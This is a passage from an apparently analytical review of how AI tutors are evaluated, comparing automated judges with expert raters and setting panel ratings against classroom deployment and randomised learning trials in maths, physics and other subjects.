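One of the paper's examples shows how a judge and an expert can agree for a poor reason. A student's program converts angles to radians but never stores the results. The reference answer and an AI answer both point this out, but the AI answer adds that the program should round the final distance instead of cutting off the decimals. Both the judge and the expert took off a point for the extra remark, even though it identified a real mistake that the reference missed. The assignment requires rounding, so a student who followed only the reference answer would still get the wrong result whenever the distance should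 round up.

### Predicting experts' labels

In 2025, more than 50 teams competed to build software that could predict expert labels for tutors' replies to students' mistakes (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*). The teams received 2,476 labelled replies and predicted the labels for another 1,547. Each reply was labelled "yes", "to some extent" or "no" on four qualities from the taxonomy of Maurya and colleagues.

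The main measure was *macro F1*. For each level, F1 combines the share of true cases that the software finds with the share of its predictions that are right. Macro F1 averages these scores across the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

| Quality | Accuracy of always choosing the commonest label | Best accuracy | Best macro F1, three levels | Best macro F1, top two merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
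| Identifies the mistake | 74% | 88% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Locates the mistake | 58% | 77% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gives guidance | 53% | 71% | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Makes the next step clear | 49% | 76% | 0.71 | 0.87 |

An accuracy of 88% for identifying the mistake is less impressive given that software that always gives the same label would reach 74%. Merging "yes" with "to some extent" raised the scores considerably, which suggests that the teams' software was least accurate on the middle level. Three of the four replies that every team got wrong were labelled "to some extent".

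Six organisers labelled 83 of the replies separately, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.64. They didn't publish a macro F1 for a human annotator, so it is unclear how close the best software came to one.

Some of the software's errors may also have been reasonable answers. The hardest dialogue was about a problem in which seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each gets "the same number of each dessert". The student worked out 6, 9 and 3, then objected that they weren't the same. One tutor, Llama-3.1-405B, explained that the three numbers don't have to match and confirmed the result. The annotators labelled this reply "no" on all four qualities, including whether it identified the mistake. Software that predicted "yes" would have been marked wrong for a defensible reading.

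### Itemised criteria and graded scales

Researchers can avoid a rating scale's middle level by replacing the scale with a list of pass-or-fail criteria for each question. For *TutorBench*, Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025) had subject experts write 15,220 criteria for 1,490 tutoring situations in subjects from biology to calculus.

In one example, a student needs a hint about a standard deviation. A reply gains five points for explaining that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation in the original units, gains one for clear formatting, and loses five for revealing the final answer. The score is the total divided by the points available. If these were the only criteria, a reply whose only fault was unclear formatting would score 83%, and one that met both positive criteria but revealed the answer would score 17%.

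Srinivasa and colleagues checked their judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, against three ratings for each of 2,475 criteria, collected from a pool of 69 experts. The judge agreed with the experts 78% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 75% of the time. The figures are comparable because both refer to individual ratings. If every criterion had one right answer and all mistakes were independent, the experts would have been right about 85% of the time and the judge about 90%, but the judge and the experts may have shared some mistakes. The researchers chose this judge because it matched human ratings better than other models did, which probably inflates its agreement figure a little.

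The judge's F1 against the majority vote was 0.82 on the most heavily weighted criteria. The best individual expert reached 0.91, presumably partly because that expert's own vote counted toward the majority.

Itemised criteria make disagreements easier to trace, because each one concerns a single statement, but they less clearly make experts agree more. If about half of the ratings were passes, 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5, lower than the 0.64 that the 2025 competition's organisers reached with a three-level scale. The comparison is rough, since TutorBench kept only situations in which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%, and those may also be harder to judge. A proper test would have the same experts rate the same answers with both itemised criteria and a three-level scale.

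A list of criteria also leaves out whatever its author didn't expect. A false remark loses no points unless a criterion covers it, and a good explanation may lose points for taking a different route from the expert's. OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT designed for learning, scored 47% on TutorBench, while GPT-5 scored 55%. Study mode often explained one part and then asked the student a question. That can be good tutoring, but an unfinished explanation meets few criteria. Srinivasa and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't suit partial replies, but add that study mode's complete replies also met fewer criteria.

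A panel could use both methods, checking the points an answer must cover against a list and rating the correctness of everything the answer says on a graded scale. With the scale, raters would catch errors that nobody thought to list.

### Judges of late 2026

The calculus study and TutorBench used judges from 2025. Models have since become much better at mathematics, so a current judge would probably miss a smaller share of calculus errors than the 6 of 19 missed in that study. In Nakamura and colleagues' comparison, only one model, an older and weaker one, fell clearly short of human agreement.

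In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) used a newer judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate replies from chatbots that middle school teachers had configured. The judge scored from 1 to 4 how well the replies followed the teachers' settings and addressed the messages. On 232 ratings of 58 exchanges, it matched the researchers' scores exactly 76.7% of the time, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.806. This kappa can't be compared directly with Van Mullem and colleagues' 0.66, because the weights and tasks differ.

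Riahi and colleagues then revised the rubric and instructions and tested the judge again on the same 58 exchanges, and kappa rose to 0.883. The kappa from before the revisions is a better guide to how the judge would do on new material, because the revisions addressed disagreements on these exchanges. But even that kappa may be too high, because two researchers reviewed the judge's scores and explanations, and it isn't clear from the paper that they had settled on their own scores first. The paper also doesn't report how closely the two researchers agreed with each other.

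Seeing an automated judge's scores can change experts' ratings. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos before and after seeing an automated judge's scores and explanations. Agreement among the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Their ratings also moved closer to the researchers' reference ratings, but by less when those references came only from people who hadn't seen the judge's output. No group rated the videos twice without seeing the judge's output, so some of the change may have come from rating the videos a second time.

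A model that is better at mathematics may not be a better judge of teaching. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) notes that skill at teaching doesn't rise with skill at solving problems on MathTutorBench, and judging teaching may be a separate skill from both. Cho and colleagues compared a model's scores with those of experienced tutors and found a rank correlation of 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 for how useful it was.

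### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

An imperfect judge can still help estimate the quality of many answers if experts rate a random sample of them:

corrected estimate = judge's result for all answers + (experts' result − judge's result on the sample)

For example, suppose an automated judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts rate a random sample of 200, of which the judge passed 160. The experts reject 18 of those 160 and pass 6 that the judge rejected, so they pass 148 in total, or 74%. The judge's pass rate on the sample was six points too high, and subtracting six points from its overall rate of 80% gives a corrected estimate of 74% for all 10,000 answers.

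The expert-rated sample alone would have given the same estimate here, but with a margin of error of about six points either way instead of just under five. Without the judge, experts would have needed to rate about 320 answers to get the smaller margin. The gain shrinks as the judge and the experts disagree more often. If three-quarters of the answers deserve to pass and the judge wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails, this correction is less precise than ignoring the judge when they disagree on more than about 19% of answers. More elaborate versions avoid this by giving a poor judge less weight.

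Researchers have to finalize the judge's instructions before they draw the sample, and the experts have to rate the sample without seeing the judge's scores. Comparing tutors also requires a sample of each tutor's replies, because a judge may make more mistakes with some tutors than with others. In the 2025 competition, the teams' predictions were wrong for about 20% of the labels on GPT-4's replies, 37% of those on the human expert tutors' replies and 41% of those on Gemini's. A correction based on GPT-4's replies could be badly wrong for Gemini's.

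Nakamura and colleagues point out that many correction methods assume each item has one true label. That is reasonable for correctness, but good teachers disagree about relevance, so there the correction only brings the judge closer to the standards of whoever rated the sample. The correction also changes only the overall percentage. In the example, the judge passed about 900 answers that the experts would have rejected, and the correction doesn't identify them.

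## Ratings compared with classroom use and learning

After the panel had finished, the calculus model wrote replies for the course forum during the autumn 2025 semester. Barghorn and colleagues recorded what the course instructor did with these replies, so the panel's ratings can be compared with the instructor's decisions about answers to current students.

### The model on the forum

By 25 November, 154 students had posted 569 questions. The model replied almost immediately under a label that identified it, and the instructor reviewed each reply within 24 hours.

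| Instructor's decision | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Endorsed unchanged | 26.3% |
| Edited | 1.4% |
| Kept, with a comment added | 27.6% |
| Deleted | 44.7% |

These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of replies out of 569, so they must be based on a different total, perhaps because some questions got no reply.

The panel had rated 75.3% of the model's answers fully correct, yet the instructor deleted almost half of its replies. In interviews, the instructor said that factual errors were less often the reason than replies that were technically correct but too complex, or that answered a different question from the one the student meant. The panel's results make this plausible. If 12.7% of the live replies were incorrect, as in the panel study, and the instructor deleted all of them, errors would account for only 28% of the deletions. The exact share is unknown because the instructor's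 explanation comes from interviews.

Students could also read replies before the instructor reviewed them, so a misleading one might stay up for most of a day before the instructor deleted it. The instructor still had to write something for nearly three-quarters of the replies, either an edit, a comment or, after a deletion, presumably a new answer.

### Why the instructor deleted correct answers

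Much of the gap disappears if the deployment is compared with the panel's other ratings. The panel found only 33.3% of answers clear and focused, so at most a third can have received the top rating on every scale. The instructor endorsed 26.3% unchanged, which is not far below that. The panel's lower ratings therefore predicted the deployment fairly well, unlike its correctness rating. The share of answers with top ratings on every scale would have been a better forecast than any single scale.

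The instructor also had to decide what to do with an incomplete answer, whereas a panel member can mark it "partially complete" and move on. Editing a reply often took more effort than adding to it or writing a new one, which explains why edits were so rare. The instructor could easily end up deleting a reply with a small flaw because that was the quickest way to deal with it.

The test questions also differed from those on the live forum. The instructor picked the 150 test questions by hand after the researchers removed those about logistics. On the live forum, students posted photos of their notes and put some questions in the wrong place. They may also have asked for more hints, which the model handled poorly. The panel classified 9% of the test questions as requests for hints, while 36% of the students in a later survey said they asked for hints on how to start. The two figures measure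 different things, since students could choose several types of question, but the difference is large.

The researchers also changed the system during the semester, adding software to read images, a step that sorted questions by type, and separate instructions for each type. The published percentages therefore combine results from several versions. The changes were meant to improve the replies, so they probably don't explain the poor result, although a misread photo or a wrongly sorted question could lead the system to answer the wrong question.

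Finally, one instructor made all the decisions. A second instructor could have reviewed a sample of the deleted replies, without knowing they had been deleted, to estimate how many were unsuitable and how many merely differed from what the first instructor would have written.

The choice of rating and the effort of fixing a reply are probably the most important explanations. Even with the same questions, system and instructor, 75% of answers could be fully correct while only 26% were good enough to leave unchanged.

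### What the students thought

Of the 610 students in the course, 186 completed a survey, and the researchers analysed the responses of the 105 who had asked at least one question about the content. These students were more positive than the instructors. 81% of them said the replies matched what they were asking well or perfectly, while the panel had judged 44.7% of answers fully aligned with the student's intent. In the survey, 72% also found the replies helpful, and 80% wanted a similar system in other courses.

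One reason may be that the instructor had removed many of the worst replies, so students browsing the forum never saw them. The survey also asked for a general impression, and a student with a few good experiences may forget a poor one. However, students usually know what they meant to ask, which the panel had to guess.

Students were more divided about trust. 39% trusted the model enough to use its answers without always checking them, and 31.5% did not. Of those who left written comments, about a third liked detailed, step-by-step explanations, and about a third preferred short hints. The panel's disagreement about relevance may therefore reflect a real difference between students.

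Students can like an AI system without learning more from it. In a study at UMass Amherst, 29 students in one section of an economics course could use tools such as ChatGPT with guidance, while 28 in another section could not. The AI group was more engaged and confident, but its exam scores were not measurably better. With so few students, the study could easily have missed any effect smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. It suggests that confidence can rise without a large gain in scores, but it is weaker evidence that AI made no difference.

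### Five levels of evidence

Most research on AI tutors evaluates the quality of the teaching but not whether students learn from it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* sorted 88 studies of conversational tutors by the strongest claim about learners that each could support.

| Level | Evidence | Example | Studies with this as their highest level | Studies reaching at least this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
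| 1 | A component or reply works | Software identifies the student's mistake | 12 | 100% |
| 2 | The teaching is good | Experts approve of a hint | 49 | 86.4% |
| 3 | Students do something better during or after tutoring | A student corrects the mistake | 17 | 30.7% |
| 4 | Students learn | They do better on a test | 9 | 11.4% |
| 5 | Learning lasts or transfers | They do better weeks later, or on a new kind of problem | 1 | 1.1% |

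The levels rank claims, not the quality of studies. A trial with 15 students and a badly written test reaches level 4, while a study in which 20 experienced teachers agree closely about 1,000 answers can reach level 2 at most, because it didn't test any students. The panel study might be far better research, but its results concern teaching, and readers would still have to assume that students learned from that teaching.

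Many of the 88 studies never set out to measure learning, so the percentages aren't failure rates either. Some tested software that predicts what a student knows, and others tested automated judges. Of the 34 studies that reported some result for learners or their tasks, 10 (29%) measured learning. That 29% is a fairer measure than 11.4% of how often researchers who look beyond the tutor's replies also measure learning.

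### Trials that measured learning

An early trial, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), both checked the answers and measured learning. It randomly gave 274 people hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints, on algebra or statistics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, and the two hint groups didn't differ significantly. Yet ChatGPT's help failed quality checks on 32% of the problems. Generating several solutions and keeping the most common answer cut this to almost zero for algebra and 13% for statistics. These error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the trial shows that average gains and error rates are separate results.

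In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger benefit. Students in a Harvard physics course studied one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class built around activities. Their median gain with the tutor was more than double that in class. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they didn't measure how much students remembered later. Students also used the tutor as part of a course where they could turn to expert teachers and classmates.

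*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also found a benefit, in an experiment with 334 university students who were preparing for an exam and were paid for good results. Some had only the textbook, some could use an AI tutor after reading on their own, and some could use it throughout.

Results from ordinary schools are more modest. LA School Report describes a trial in which Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low randomly assigned students in 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise maths with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Over a school year, this raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, much the same as practice on Khan Academy without the AI. If the trial had compared Khanmigo only with no extra practice, the gains would have seemed to come from the AI, although students could have got them from the exercises.

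*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, separated the effect of AI help from the effect of practice more carefully. More than 6,000 middle-school students used the same maths software and were randomly assigned to have AI help or not, and to have to master each step before moving to the next or not. Students with AI worked more slowly and tried fewer questions, but were more accurate on the questions they reached. On a test of practised and unpractised material a week later, the most promising gains came from combining AI with the mastery rule, but these were only marginally significant and mostly limited to practised material.

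### Results from November and December 2026

In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) reported on two studies led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. One followed 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a maths practice site with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. That would move an average student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. But students partly chose how much to practise, and the keener ones might have done better anyway.

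In the other study, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors at the University of Maryland to add an AI assistant to their classes in autumn 2025. The other 15 taught the same courses without it. Students in the classes with the assistant were less engaged and got lower grades. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Goblins result, although with only 15 professors in each group, a few unusual classes could have a large effect. The two studies tested different products on students of different ages, so they don't contradict each other.

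Two reports from Cambridge compared AI with human tutors in maths. In the first, Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan gave students aged 16 to 18 two sets of difficult questions, with help from either a human tutor, an AI tutor or an internet search. Eastmoney's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that students were assigned to groups at random, that each set lasted 20 minutes, and that both kinds of tutor gave hints instead of answers. The researchers analysed the answers of 149 students. AI may have helped students keep trying, but human tutors were better at helping them master hard problems and reducing their stress. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, a commentary on the article, notes that students also found the work easier with a human tutor.

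This experiment measures how students work with a tutor more than what they learn. University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) lists measures such as the number of questions attempted, the effort students reported and the difficulty of the questions they chose. Students had help with both sets, so a good score on the second could come from the help itself. The experiment is probably level 3 on the five-level scale.

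The other report, apparently about a separate study, came out on 1 December 2026. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* concludes that teaching maths with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that the AI tool in the study struggled to give students high-quality feedback. A panel rating only correctness would have missed this weakness.

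### A trial in which tutors judged every message

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM Team and the maths platform Eedi collected expert judgements and learning results in the same trial. The participants were 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive written hints and 74 to chat with a tutor. They also randomised each chat, so that a human tutor either worked alone or supervised LearnLM, Google's teaching model.

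The supervising tutors had to revise each of LearnLM's drafts until they would be happy to send it themselves. They sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged and about 2% more after changing one or two characters, often to remove an emoji.

| Result after help | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
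| Right on at least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row comes closest to measuring learning, because students answered that question without new help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points in that row, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the human tutors may have been just as good. Immediate success can exaggerate a benefit. Students helped by human tutors did 26 points better than those given written hints when they retried the same question, but only 4.5 points better on the next unit.

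The LearnLM tutors approved drafts nearly three times as often as the calculus instructor endorsed replies, but this doesn't mean LearnLM was three times as good, because the tasks differed. LearnLM wrote short messages in a conversation, so a tutor could approve a mediocre one and correct it in the next. The calculus model had to answer a whole question in one public reply. LearnLM was also given a description of the misconception behind the student's wrong answer, while the calculus model had to infer the misconception from the question.

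University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes a similar randomised trial on essays. The tool suggests feedback for teaching assistants to keep, edit or discard, and they agreed with 88% of its judgments. Among the 354 students in the trial, those who got feedback prepared with the tool made better revisions than those who got feedback from humans alone. The difference was roughly equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile. Better revisions show that students used the feedback, but not that they would write a better essay next time.

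### Whether ratings predict gains

High approval and good results in the same trial don't show that one predicts the other. Researchers would have to check whether students learned more from answers that experts rated higher. The LearnLM trial's main results compare types of help, not sessions with better and worse drafts.

Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the tutor review that makes the trial ethical also hides the link between ratings and learning gains. When a tutor rewrites a poor draft, the student never sees the original, so it might not harm learning even if it would have done so unedited. Tutors may also edit more when a student is frustrated, and frustrated students may learn less whatever the tutor sends.

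Older research on teachers offers some indirect evidence. In the Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, trained observers rated videos of lessons in American schools, and researchers compared the ratings with pupils' gains on tests. The project's 2012 report found that pupils of higher-rated teachers tended to gain more under all five rating schemes tested, but the relationship was modest, and a reliable rating required several lessons. The observers watched whole lessons by teachers who knew their pupils. Ratings of single AI answers are based on less information, so they may well predict learning less accurately.

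Unreliable measurements also make any relationship look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of gains)

If the true correlation between expert ratings and test scores is 0.6 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.3. A weak correlation could therefore mean that the experts value the wrong things, or only that they rated too few answers and the test was too short.

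In a direct test, researchers could randomly show each student either the higher-rated or the lower-rated of two answers to the same question, unedited, and later ask a related question without help. For ethical reasons, they would probably leave out answers with known errors, so the test would cover ratings of teaching better than ratings of correctness. If the better-rated answers raised the success rate on the later question from 60.7% to 66.2%, the same difference as in the LearnLM trial, researchers would need about 1,200 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A large tutoring platform could provide that many students, unlike a course forum with 154 users.

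### What ratings of single answers miss

A tutoring question can be good in itself but come at the wrong time. All five LearnLM tutors who gave interviews praised the model for regularly asking students to explain their thinking, but 44.3% of the tutors' edits adjusted the pace, often because the questions had gone on for too long. One tutor imitated a student who had already found the answer: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" A panel that saw each question by itself would probably have rated most of them highly.

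Raters may also reward a complete solution that leaves the student with nothing to do. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested two chatbots with high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints written with teachers largely avoided this harm. Raters using a completeness scale could easily score the ordinary chatbot above the hint version.

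A tutor that gives very good answers can still show only a small benefit in a trial if many students rarely use it. LA School Report describes a study in which students used an AI tutoring program for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the intended hour. Education Week (2026) cites a study in which 40% to 47% of students left to work independently never used the AI. If only half of the students use a tutor, its average effect on the whole class will be about half its effect on the users.

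Learning also depends on what happens after the answer. The calculus model gave one reply per question, and some students asked for a chat instead, where they could have said what they still didn't understand. The choice of the next exercise can also matter. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes a five-month trial in high schools that paired an AI tutor with software for choosing practice problems. Students whose problems adapted to their progress did better on a final exam taken without help than students with a fixed sequence, though ratings of the tutor's answers could have been identical in both groups.

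### What ratings catch that trials may not

Trials usually report averages, which a rare error barely changes. If a false explanation lowered the test scores of 1% of students by a full standard deviation, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. Khanmigo's overall effect was six to eight times as large, and measuring it took 18 schools. The test might also not include a question on the topic that the tutor got wrong.

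An expert who reads the false explanation can see at once that it is false and say why. In the LearnLM trial, the tutors later found five factual errors, about 0.1% of all drafts, but they searched only the 926 drafts that someone had edited or rewritten. The count excludes any error that a tutor approved without noticing, so 0.1% is a minimum.

Whether even that rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* argues that AI tutors should have to beat not only human tutors but also textbooks and older tutoring software, which it says have almost no errors. However, a mistake in a chat reaches one student rather than everyone who uses a textbook.

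Panels can also miss rare errors if they read too few answers. A random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one example of an error that affects 1 answer in 100, but only a 26% chance if the error affects 1 in 1,000. A panel would need to read about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of encountering the rarer error, and raters could still overlook it.
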